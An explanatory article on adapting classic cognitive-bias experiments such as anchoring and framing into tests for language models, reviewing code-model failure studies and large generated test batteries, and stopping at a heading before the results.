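# Using human cognitive biases to design tests for language models

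## What cognitive biases are, and what a test borrowed from them can show

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of judgment from a stated standard of correctness. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea prominent in the 1970s with short written problems that most people got wrong in the same direction. Since 2022, researchers have been giving problems of this kind to language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code on request. A bias-inspired probe is a test based on a known human bias. It checks whether something that shifts people's answers also shifts the model's. Such probes are useful because a model can write almost anything, so nobody can list its possible errors in advance, and fifty years of psychology research suggests where to look. The meaning of a positive result is less clear, because it depends partly on what the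 original experiments established about people, some of which is still in dispute.

### The experiments on people

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) started from the idea that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. They compared these to the way people judge distance by eye, where an object seems nearer when its outlines are sharper. This usually works because distant things tend to look blurrier, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. A psychologist can therefore detect a shortcut by finding the conditions under which it fails.

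People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Words that begin with K, for example, come to mind more easily than words with K in third place. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. For most of the letters, 105 people chose the first position and 47 chose the third, and the median estimate was that the first position is twice as common. All five letters are actually more common in third place, and the experimenters picked them for that reason from the only eight consonants that are. The heuristic would have given the right answer for most other consonants, so the result is good evidence that people use it but poor evidence of how often it misleads them in daily life. Likewise, a model's failure rate on questions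 chosen to provoke failure is poor evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number or partial answer seen beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, from the 1974 article, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants. They first judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512.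 The correct answer is 40,320.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students read the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Only 22% of this group took the certain option. The effect can persist even after people notice the conflict. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported that respondents who saw their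 own conflicting answers were puzzled and reread the problems, but still wanted to give both answers while also wanting to be consistent.

Kahneman and Shane Frederick later proposed that many heuristics share one process, attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of the hard one they were asked. In his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman illustrated it with a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers had almost no correlation when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, as if students were judging their whole lives by their love lives.

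The case of Tom W. is a stricter test, because it bears on how people reach their answer. One group read a sketch of a graduate student who was orderly, a little dull and fond of science fiction, then ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them, knowing that the sketch rested on unreliable tests from his schooldays. With such weak evidence they should have favoured the large fields, but the experimenters had written the sketch to fit the small ones, and the likelihood rankings followed resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Kahneman's definition leaves anchoring out, because an anchor suggests a value for the right quantity rather than replacing it with another quantity. Psychologists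 have several rival explanations of anchoring.

### Putting a number on anchoring

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned the demonstration into a measurement. A calibration group first estimated each quantity with no anchor. The experimenters then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, so that an anchor was equally extreme on every question. Their anchoring index is

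(median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

For the United Nations question, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which applies the index to language models, puts the usual human value at 0.4 to 0.6. The study ran each question 100 times with each anchor and counted a clear case of anchoring when the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4.

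The index is one example of a bias score, which measures how far the answer moves between two versions of a question and is positive when it moves in the same direction as people's answers. The 2025 version takes the absolute value, so a model whose estimates reliably moved away from the anchor (a reversed bias) would score the same as one whose estimates moved towards it. When quantities range from dozens to millions, a gap of 1,000 is enormous for some and trivial for others. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) therefore takes logarithms of the estimates and the anchors, so that a doubling counts equally at any scale.

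### When a shifted answer is an error

Calling an answer biased requires a standard, and the classic experiments do not all use the same one. In the letter study, the standard is a count of words in English text. The disease problem has no correct answer of this kind. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that people are entitled to their own attitudes to risk, so neither the cautious answer nor the gamble is wrong by itself. Their standard there was invariance, which means that two descriptions people recognise as equivalent when they see them together should lead to the same preference when they see them apart. A model's single answer to the disease problem therefore cannot be marked as biased, because the error lies in the inconsistency between its answers to the two descriptions.

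Anchoring is the contested case, because calling it an error assumes that the anchor carries no information. That assumption is reasonable when people watch a wheel of fortune produce the number, but less so when the number simply appears in a question. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, and then how long it was. These students' median answer was 1,500 miles, compared with 800 miles from students who saw no anchor and 300 miles from students who were first asked about 70 miles. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor brought estimates closer to the truth. Someone who knows little about a river and assumes the questioner picked a sensible figure has good reason to move towards it. On this view, the students' mistake, if they made one, was to trust the questioner, and anchors should have the largest effect on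 quantities people know least about. This seems to be the pattern, since anchors move estimates of daily births in the United States a lot and estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York only a little.

One way to test the dispute is to keep the number the same and change its stated source. Jhang gives models identical anchors, described either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source, and subtracts one index from the other. A model that shifts its answer only for the reliable source is doing what a careful person would do. Equal shifts in both cases would be much harder to defend. Jhang points out that the test is still limited, because a model that already knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both anchors.

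### Which effects have held up

Many well-known results in psychology have been hard to reproduce, so a test for models could in principle imitate an effect that people do not show. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the report of the first Many Labs project, covers repeats of 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Ten of the effects replicated consistently. The 1981 framing problem and the 1995 anchoring questions, which Klein et al. list among the 13 in the project's data paper, were both in that group. The other three effects, one with a weak result and two that failed, came from social psychology and concerned prejudice after imagined contact with another group and the influence of seeing flags or money. The project did not repeat the letter study.

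In the Many Labs replication of anchoring, experimenters gave participants a true bound on a quantity rather than asking them to compare it with an arbitrary number. People who learned that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet gave a mean estimate of 11,800 feet, and people who learned that it is lower than 45,500 feet gave 34,500. The shift is large and real, but a true bound is information about the height, so the replication does not settle whether the shift is an error.

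Evidence that obviously irrelevant numbers act as anchors is mixed. A 2003 experiment found that business students would pay more for goods when the last two digits of their social security number were high. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) and Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) rolled dice in front of participants and found no effect on the prices at which people would sell. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, also found no effect from a number that merely appeared in the surroundings. Many tests for language models use irrelevant anchors like these, whose effect on people is less well established than that of relevant anchors.

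### From questionnaire to prompt

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large collection of text. Instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant by training it on example requests and answers. Developers also train many recent systems, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. The pretraining text almost certainly includes accounts of the disease problem and the wheel of fortune. Researchers call it contamination when the training text contains a test or its known results.

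To test a model for a bias, researchers write a control prompt and a treatment prompt that ask the same question, but only the treatment contains the element meant to trigger the bias. For anchoring, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a control prompt that asks for an estimate on an 11-point percentage scale. The treatment prompt asks for the same estimate but first tells the model to compare the quantity with a given number. The measured effect is the difference between the two estimates.

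Psychologists usually give the two versions to different people, because anyone who has seen one may remember it. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the other version, so researchers can give both to the same model. However, a hundred runs of one model differ mostly because it picks its words partly at random, not because they differ in knowledge as a hundred people would, so a significant result across those runs is little evidence about other models or other questions. The extra sentence in a treatment prompt can also affect the answer regardless of the number it contains. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) guards against this by placing an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before each question and comparing every anchored prompt with a closely matched control.

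### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a model's estimates move towards the anchor. Researchers and commentators draw at least three conclusions from results like this, often together: that the model answers as people do, that it does so for the same reason, and that the test is a good way to find failures. Each could be true without the other two.

To show that a model gives the same answers as people, researchers need to test both on matched questions and find that their answers shift in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. They also need questions that cannot have been in the model's training data. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reruns the United Nations question on models with the original anchors of 10 and 65. This is a sensible check that the method can detect anchoring at all, but it is weak evidence that models answer like people, since a model could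 have learned the published result along with the question.

The claim about reasons needs much more evidence. Even among people, the same kind of error can have different causes. People judge seven-letter words ending in "ing" to be more common than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, which is impossible, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. They make this error because words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. Most people also judge that Linda, a former philosophy student with a history of activism, is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This breaks the same rule of probability, but the cause is her resemblance to a feminist. Matching answers from a person and a model therefore don't show that the causes match, and Jhang accordingly declines to infer internal causes from behaviour.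 Better evidence comes from changing the model's training, or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes a prompt), and seeing whether the bias changes. Even with a complete explanation of anchoring in a model, we would need an agreed explanation of anchoring in people to compare it with.

Whether the tests are good at finding failures is a separate question, and it depends little on whether models resemble people. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), who first used the approach on code-writing models in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, took the biases as hints about where to look and did not rely on a full account of the models' inner workings. For their purpose, a reversed bias would be as useful as a human one. Showing that the tests are good at finding failures requires evidence that the failures matter to someone who uses the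 model, and that other methods would have missed them or found them only with more effort. One obvious method to compare against is red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail.

A large shift in an estimate may not change the decision that follows. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a patient who might have a blood clot in the lung. Some doctors first judged whether the chance of a clot was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90%. Their estimates then averaged 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one. The doctors next chose what to do, with options ranging from waiting to tests, drugs or hospital admission. The anchor had no detectable effect on how aggressively they treated the patient, though the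 study scored treatment on only three levels and most doctors fell on the middle one, so it could have missed a small effect. A test that measured only the estimates would have found a serious bias without showing that the doctors chose much the same care with either anchor.

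## The first failure tests, on code-writing models

Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a version of the language model GPT-3 trained further on public code from GitHub. A programmer gave it the start of a file, such as a function's name and a comment describing what the function should do, and Codex predicted the rest. Jones and Steinhardt chose code for their tests because the model can write almost anything, yet test cases can settle whether the program is right. Counting how often one exact output appears is uninformative when outputs can vary so much. They wanted to find kinds of error that recur across many prompts even when the wrong programs look different, since some kinds do far more harm than others. For example, code that deletes every file in a home directory may do irreversible damage, while code that fails to run is only a nuisance.

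### The three steps

Each test starts from a human bias and a guess about a similar failure in the model. The experimenters change a prompt in a way that leaves the task the same but should trigger the failure, then measure how far accuracy falls. They also check the outputs for signs of that particular failure, because many kinds of unfamiliar text might lower accuracy, and a drop shows only that the model is sensitive to the change. If a line they planted turns up in the model's program, they know much more about what went wrong. The procedure needs no access to the model's training data or internal workings.

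Most of the prompts came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem has a function heading, a description with a few examples, a reference solution and test cases. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex and CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce. On unaltered problems, Codex solved 32.9% and CodeGen about 25%.

### Four biases turned into code

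Jones and Steinhardt took from the framing effect the general idea that people let irrelevant features of a problem influence their answers. They placed an unrelated function in front of each HumanEval problem. The function combined the heading and description of another, randomly chosen problem with a one-line body such as `pass`, which does nothing in Python. Codex's accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on which of five lines they used, and CodeGen's fell to between 1.5% and 11.0%. On average, 81% of Codex's outputs contained the added line, compared with 4.5% when the prompt did not include it. Codex copied one of the five lines, `return False`, even into functions whose headings called for a different type of result.

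The anchoring test used a nearly correct function instead of an unrelated one. The experimenters took the first few lines of the reference solution and finished them with something wrong, such as a loop that prints each input. Below this they put the real problem and the same first few lines for the model to complete. When the prompt contained at least one line of the solution, the planted loop appeared in 32% to 61% of Codex's programs. Many of these were not plain copies, and Codex sometimes worked the loop into a program that otherwise followed the right method. Of all its outputs, 3% to 11% contained the loop and still passed the tests. This resembles a person adjusting too little from a starting number more closely than the copying in the framing test does.

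The size of the effect depended on how much of the solution the prompt gave away. These are Codex's results with the printing loop:

| Solution lines in the prompt | Correct without the wrong function | Correct with it | Exact copies of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 34.1% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 29.9% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 57.0% | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 64.6% | 51.2% | 15.9% |
| 7 | 70.9% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

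With no solution lines, the wrong function did no harm. With one, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, and exact copies became five times as common. (The rows cover different sets of problems, because the experimenters left out any problem whose whole solution would have appeared in the prompt.) The pattern was much the same with a second wrong ending, which joined the inputs together as text, and with versions in which the two functions had different names. A likely explanation is that when an opening from earlier in the prompt appeared again, Codex continued it the same way. Anchors affect people even without a repeated opening.

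To test for the availability heuristic, the experimenters needed a wrong program that was more familiar than the right one. They guessed that programmers more often transform numbers before combining them, as in adding up squares, than after, as in squaring a sum. Across 12 combinations of operations, Codex got 50% right in the usual order and 17% in the reverse order. When reversing the order led to an error, 75% of the wrong programs used the usual order. For instance, when asked for a function that squares the sum of its inputs, Codex named it `square_sum` but wrote code that summed the squares.

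This is the weakest of the four experiments. It tested 12 combinations, so 50% and 17% correspond to six and two correct programs. When the experimenters reworded the prompts to look more like ordinary code, only 27.2% of the errors were swaps to the usual order, which fits three errors out of eleven, although none were swaps the other way. They also did not count how often each order occurs on GitHub. If their guess was right, the failure is almost the opposite of the human one, because people in the letter study more easily recalled the rarer words, whereas Codex would have been favouring the more common program.

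The attribute-substitution test used prompts in which a function's name contradicted its description. For example, a prompt might ask for a function called `product_plus_2` that returns the sum of its inputs. The experimenters wrote 90 such prompts around three operations that Codex could already handle, so its baseline score was 100%. With a misleading name, the score fell to between 4.4% and 4.6%, depending on where the name appeared. Codex wrote the function that the name described on 52% to 80% of the prompts. The size of this effect leaves little doubt that Codex relied on names. It is less clear that Codex replaced a hard question with an easier one, since multiplying two numbers and adding 2 is, if anything, more complicated than adding them.

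### Deleting too many files

Jones and Steinhardt then used the same bias to look for a failure with serious consequences. They reasoned that a model that simplifies hard requests might also simplify a condition with several parts. They asked Codex to write code that deletes every file in a directory that imports all of several named packages (bundles of ready-made code that a program can load). In one case the packages were statsmodels, plotly, seaborn and scipy, but Codex's program deleted any file containing the words "import statsmodels". It would therefore have deleted a file that imported statsmodels and none of the others. In other cases Codex's program deleted any file that imported at least one of the packages. Both shortcuts are simpler than the correct check, because the program can delete a file at the first match without looking for the remaining packages.

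The experiment used ten random selections of packages at each length from one to six. Codex's code was correct on 90% of prompts with one or two packages, but it wrongly deleted files on at least 80% of prompts with three or more. As the list grew, Codex also more often checked for only the first package, which fits the idea that it switches to an easier task as the real one gets harder. However, the prompts said "both" for two packages and "all of" for three or more, so the sudden change at three may be partly due to the wording. When the prompts described the function instead of asking for it, Codex still wrote many programs that deleted too much, but it also produced more harmless failures, such as endless lists of imports.

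This experiment is the strongest support for the approach because the prediction came before the failure, covered the form of the error as well as its frequency, and concerned an error that a user would care about.

### The psychologists' questions, put to GPT-3

Jones and Steinhardt also gave GPT-3 two of the original experiments. To test anchoring, they used 14 of the 15 quantities from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study and set the anchors 20% or 50% above and below the true value. One prompt stated that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. With the 50% anchors, GPT-3's estimate moved towards the anchor in 42.9% of cases and away from it in 10.7%. With the 20% anchors, the figures were 28.6% and 10.7%. On average, 41% of the outputs were gibberish, so the 14 questions produced few usable answers.

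The answers that did make sense are also a problem, because about two-thirds of the revised estimates matched the anchor exactly. Copying a number from the prompt is a cruder response than partial adjustment, and it contradicts the prompt, since a river longer than 1,000 miles can't be exactly 1,000 miles long. The anchors were also true bounds, as in the Many Labs replication, so they gave real information about the answer.

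The framing replication is more solid. It used 704 versions of the disease problem, which varied the number of people at risk, the chance of saving them, and the order and labels of the options. When the chance of saving everyone was below one-half, as in the original, GPT-3 took the gamble 11.3% of the time if the prompt was worded in terms of people saved and 60.0% if it was worded in terms of people dying. Of Tversky and Kahneman's students, 28% and 78% took it. When the chance was above one-half, GPT-3 gambled 84.4% and 93.8% of the time, so most of the framing effect disappeared. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, because the gamble is then less risky, but they did not test any people. Contamination is also a concern, because the prompts kept the original format.

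### What the psychology contributed

The planted `pass` test shares with the disease problem only the very general idea that something irrelevant can change the output. Unlike the disease problem, it has a right answer, adds new text to the prompt, and involves neither gains nor losses. Jones and Steinhardt themselves suggest a plainer explanation for the errors. Unfinished functions may often appear next to each other on GitHub, so a model trained to predict such files would be right to output a second `pass`. Likewise, programs on GitHub may match their names more often than their comments. Jones and Steinhardt still consider the tests useful because they reveal a kind of error, whatever one decides the correct behaviour should have been. That is a good defence of the tests as a way to find failures, but it doesn't support the idea that Codex and people make mistakes for the same reasons.

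Jones and Steinhardt use people only as a reference system, meaning something similar enough to a language model to suggest hypotheses about it. They name evolution and complex systems, such as ecosystems or economies, as other possible references. They note that models may fail in ways that no known system does, so researchers also need methods that start from the models themselves.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, a 2022 blog post on what to reason from when predicting future AI systems, Steinhardt gave current machine learning a rough weight of 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3, which is less than 3% of the total. Humans scored low partly because they are a single example rather than a broad class. In the comments on *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, an earlier post in the same series, he wrote that we probably give humans too much weight by default, because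 intuitions about people already shape how we think about intelligent agents. These weights are for forecasting. A source of test ideas can be much less reliable and still be worth using, because trying a bad idea takes only a few prompts.

The case that the psychology was necessary is weaker. Programmers had been renaming variables to fool code models before 2022, in research on adversarial attacks, and later studies of misleading names mostly build on that work. They also draw on research into shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer and fails when that feature accompanies a wrong one. Neither line of work needed Kahneman and Tversky. The biases gave Jones and Steinhardt a ready list of things to try and a prediction of what each failure should look like. The file-deletion test shows that this can be valuable, although a programmer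 worried about conditions with several parts could also have thought of that test.

### Misleading names and comments since 2022

No published study appears to have rerun the 2022 prompts on recent models, but several have run similar tests, most of them resembling the misleading-name test. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave models finished programs with misleading names, such as a summing function called `compute_max`, and asked what each program would output. This test is fairer than the 2022 one because the code alone determines the answer. Scores for GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick fell by between 0.3 and 8.9 percentage points on two sets of problems.

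Even these losses don't show that the models followed the misleading names. In six of the eight comparisons, strings that were hard to tell apart lowered accuracy more than misleading words did. DeepSeek V3's accuracy, for example, fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with the confusable strings but only to 88.8% with the misleading names. A model can lose accuracy because it no longer has helpful names, mixes up the variables, or follows a false name, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

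In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes by replacing the names in a program with either neutral placeholders such as `var0` or names borrowed from an unrelated program. Borrowed names cut the rate of correct completions on HumanEval problems by 17% to 34% in four models from 2024 or earlier. Placeholders cut it by at most 6%, and one model did slightly better with them. The models also had to choose between a true description of a piece of code and a description of the program the names came from. GPT-4o-mini picked the true description 99% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 76% of the time with borrowed names. Its answers moved towards the meaning of the false names, which is the kind of evidence needed for the third step of the 2022 procedure. But when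 the surrounding code was enough to determine whether a variable held a number, text or something else, a false name made no significant difference to the answer.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. When a name or comment contradicted the code, accuracy in predicting a program's output fell by 39.7 points on average, and up to 49% of answers followed the false cue. The study used four small open models and 45 sets of short programs, and included a pair of programs only if it produced a conflict in at least one of the models. As with the letters in the availability study, this selection makes the result poor evidence of how common the failure is. The same models also wrote tests for these programs, and in 18% to 42% of the checks, the expected behaviour was the one the misleading cue described. Such an error could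 outlast the conversation, because a developer may later use the faulty test to judge correct code.

People make similar mistakes. Shen and colleagues cite research that found a familiar-looking pattern in code can lead programmers to misinterpret it at first. This is a closer human parallel to the misleading-name test than attribute substitution is, and it comes from research on programming rather than the classic work on judgment.

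Coding agents, which edit whole projects rather than completing single functions, face the same conflict when a project's instructions are out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which shares a name with the 2022 model but is a later product. In each of 40 small projects, the existing code followed one convention and the instruction file asked for another. The projects covered every kind of choice in both directions, so a general preference for one convention could not explain the result. The agents tended to follow the file, and the paper proposes adding one sentence that tells the agent to follow the existing code and report any mismatch. As in 2022, it is debatable whether the behaviour is an error, because a user who has just rewritten the instructions would want the agent to follow them.

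### Irrelevant and faulty code since 2022

Irrelevant material seems to harm recent models much less than it harmed Codex. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) inserted an unrelated snippet into long Java and COBOL code and then asked questions about the code. Most models stayed fairly stable wherever the snippet was placed, though they were slightly weaker on the longest code. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested two reasoning models on 1,055 competition-style programming problems. When the problem came with a long additional input, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 87% to 85% and gpt-oss-120b's from 89% to 88%.

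The extra material in the long input still shortened the models' intermediate reasoning, by about a quarter for Qwen3.5-27B and about a third for gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy fell more in other setups, to 81% and 83% when the problem came in a multi-turn conversation. When the prompt contained two tasks, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on one of them was only 51%. A tester who looked only for copied lines, as in 2022, would miss these failures.

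These studies differ from the 2022 framing test in too many ways for a comparison to measure progress exactly. Codex had no instruction tuning and continued whatever file it was given, so a placeholder function at the top was evidence about what might come next. An assistant that receives an explicit question has much less reason to treat stray code as a pattern to continue.

Models still have trouble with faulty code that is relevant to the task. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) examined how four models adapt existing code to a new setting, where code that used to work may be wrong. The models often overlooked such bugs and reproduced them. This is similar to the 2022 anchoring test, except that the user has asked the model to reuse the code, so the model should keep most of it. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) examines buggy code that is not in the prompt. Its tasks come from projects whose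 developers introduced a bug and later fixed it, and in one example GPT-3.5 wrote the original buggy line again. Since the training data may contain both versions, this is closer to what Jones and Steinhardt meant by availability than to anchoring.

### Human biases in code review

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, returned to named human biases, this time in models that search code for security flaws. They kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. To test framing, they varied the wording of the task, for example by asking the model either to verify that the code met security standards or to identify threats. To test anchoring, they gave the model an earlier verdict that the code was safe or vulnerable. They also tested the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect affects judgments about other things. For this,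 they attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.

All eight models changed some of their verdicts. Susceptibility, measured by comparing results under reassuring and alarming text, averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. Some models showed a reversed bias on anchoring and the halo effect, so that reassuring text made them more likely to report a flaw. Models were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible on flaws they could find only by working out what the code does as on flaws with a recognisable surface pattern.

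Alarming text made the models flag more of the vulnerable code, but also more of the safe code, by nearly the same amount. When a model switched its verdict to vulnerable, it often could not identify the actual flaw. The text had made the models more willing to call code vulnerable, but no better at finding flaws. Shahriar and colleagues could see this because they asked for the location and nature of each flaw as well as a verdict, which serves the same purpose as Jones and Steinhardt's third step.

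Some of these shifts may not be mistakes. An earlier scan is normally some evidence about the code, and a request to look for threats can reasonably be read as a request to report doubtful cases. The author's job title is a weaker reason to change a verdict, and it had the smallest average effect of the three.

How much these failures matter in practice depends partly on how often such cues occur. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) counts them in DevGPT, a collection of real prompts from developers. Wording that might trigger a framing effect appeared in 0.47% of the coding prompts, and anchoring language appeared in 0.11%. These are minimum figures for a particular set of biases in what developers type. They leave out misleading names and outdated comments in the code itself, where the later studies found some of the clearest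 failures.

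## Large batteries of generated tests

Early studies of biases in language models mostly reused psychologists' problems. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve of them. It got six right, and the other six answers were mistakes that people often make. However, small changes to the problems led to answers that few people would give. One prompt described a city where 85% of the taxis were green and 15% were blue, but GPT-3 put the chance that a taxi in an accident was black at 20%. Binz and Schulz suspected that the famous versions of the problems were in GPT-3's training text, so its human-like answers to them were weak evidence.

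Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a population doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days, but many people say 30. The most capable version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time, people 55%, ChatGPT-3.5 15% and ChatGPT-4 never. The earliest models also rarely gave it, because most of their answers were nonsense or wrong in some other way. A low rate of human-like errors can therefore come from a very good model or a very poor one. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* also separates human-like errors from others. Most of the wrong answers it reports were not human-like, and GPT-3.5, which made human-like errors most often, made them in only 21.7%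 of cases.

### Writing 30,000 tests from templates

A few dozen problems cover few biases and situations, so later researchers had computers write the tests. Simon Malberg and colleagues built one of the largest sets for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. For each of the 188 cognitive biases in a chart, they searched Google Scholar for publications that mention the bias in connection with decisions and have "management" or "managerial" in the title. They ranked the biases by number of results and took the top 30, then replaced three they could not see how to test and two that duplicated others.

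The number of results is a rough guide to a bias's importance. Conservatism, which here means changing one's mind too little after new evidence, came second with 10,600 results, and the framing effect came 27th with 451. But the word "conservatism" has other meanings in management research, such as caution in accounting.

For each bias, the researchers wrote a control template and a treatment template with gaps for the details. They then asked GPT-4o to name eight kinds of manager in each of 25 industry groups and to invent a decision for each manager. The researchers read through the resulting 200 scenarios and replaced those for three industry groups that contained something implausible. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the templates to suit each scenario. When a gap appeared in both templates, the program filled it once and copied the text across, so that the two prompts would not differ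 by accident. Five versions for each combination of the 30 biases and 200 scenarios gave 30,000 pairs of prompts.

This is one of the anchoring tests, slightly condensed:

| | Control prompt | Treatment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | You are a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, setting a budget to promote a new service on social media. | The same |
| Added question | None | Do you intend to allocate more than 87%? |
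| Main question | Which allocation level do you choose? | The same |
| Options | 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% | The same |

A random generator supplied the 87. The tested model could reason in writing before it chose an option, and a second request extracted the choice from its answer. Because models tend to favour options in certain positions, the researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests. The whole project cost $793.55 in model usage fees, which helps explain the appeal of this approach.

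Malberg and colleagues checked 300 randomly chosen tests by hand, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result. This suggests that about 1% of the whole set is faulty, but ten tests are too few to estimate the rate for any single bias. If one in ten of the tests for some bias were faulty, a sample of ten would contain no faulty tests about a third of the time. The researchers also used a program to check whatever instructions it could, which covered seven biases. In the anchoring tests, for instance, GPT-4o followed the instruction to leave numbers out of the situation 98.4% of the time. A stray number there could act as a second anchor.

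These checks show that GPT-4o filled the gaps properly, but they can't show that each template measures the bias it is named after. The test for the illusion of control, in which people overrate their influence on events, puts the model in charge of an activity with a usual success rate of 50%. Some versions add that the model knows this kind of activity very well. The test counts any estimate above 50% as bias, although experience is a good reason to expect better odds. In the availability test, the model estimates the probability of an outcome, and the treatment prompt mentions a recent example of it. The example may work as a vivid reminder, but it is also evidence that such outcomes occur.

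The anchoring template has a related weakness. It gives no facts about the company or the campaign, so a model might reasonably take the 87 as a hint.

### How the score works

The bias score compares how far the two answers lie from chosen reference points:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) ÷ the larger of |a₁ − y₁| and |a₂ − y₂|

Here a₁ is the answer to the control prompt, a₂ is the answer to the treatment prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are reference points on the same scale. The factor k is 1 or −1, set so that the score is positive when the model's answer moves the way people's answers do. Suppose both reference points are an anchor at option 10, and the model chooses option 4 without the anchor and option 7 with it. The distances from the anchor are 6 and 3, so with k = 1 the score is (6 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.5.

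Most of the tests use a simpler form without reference points:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) ÷ the larger of a₁ and a₂

This version can give different scores to shifts of the same size and direction, depending on where they fall on the scale. For a bias that should raise the answer on a seven-point scale, k is −1. A model that moves from option 1 to option 3 scores −1 × (1 − 3) ÷ 3 = 0.67, while a model that moves from option 5 to option 7 scores −1 × (5 − 7) ÷ 7 = 0.29. The first score is more than twice the second, though both models moved two steps up. Numbering the options from the other end of the scale would swap the two scores.

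The sign of a score is therefore easier to interpret than its size. Two models, or two biases, can have different averages simply because their answers start from different parts of the scale. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), which reuses 30 of the tests on reasoning models, avoids this problem by dividing the shift by the length of the scale. A two-step shift then scores 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 wherever it starts.

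The score also shouldn't be compared with the anchoring index of Jacowitz and Kahneman, although both are often near 0.4. Their index divides the shift by the distance between two anchors, whereas this score divides it by an option number or a distance from a reference point. The battery includes no answers from people, so it can't show whether a model's shift is larger or smaller than a person's.

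### Results for 20 models

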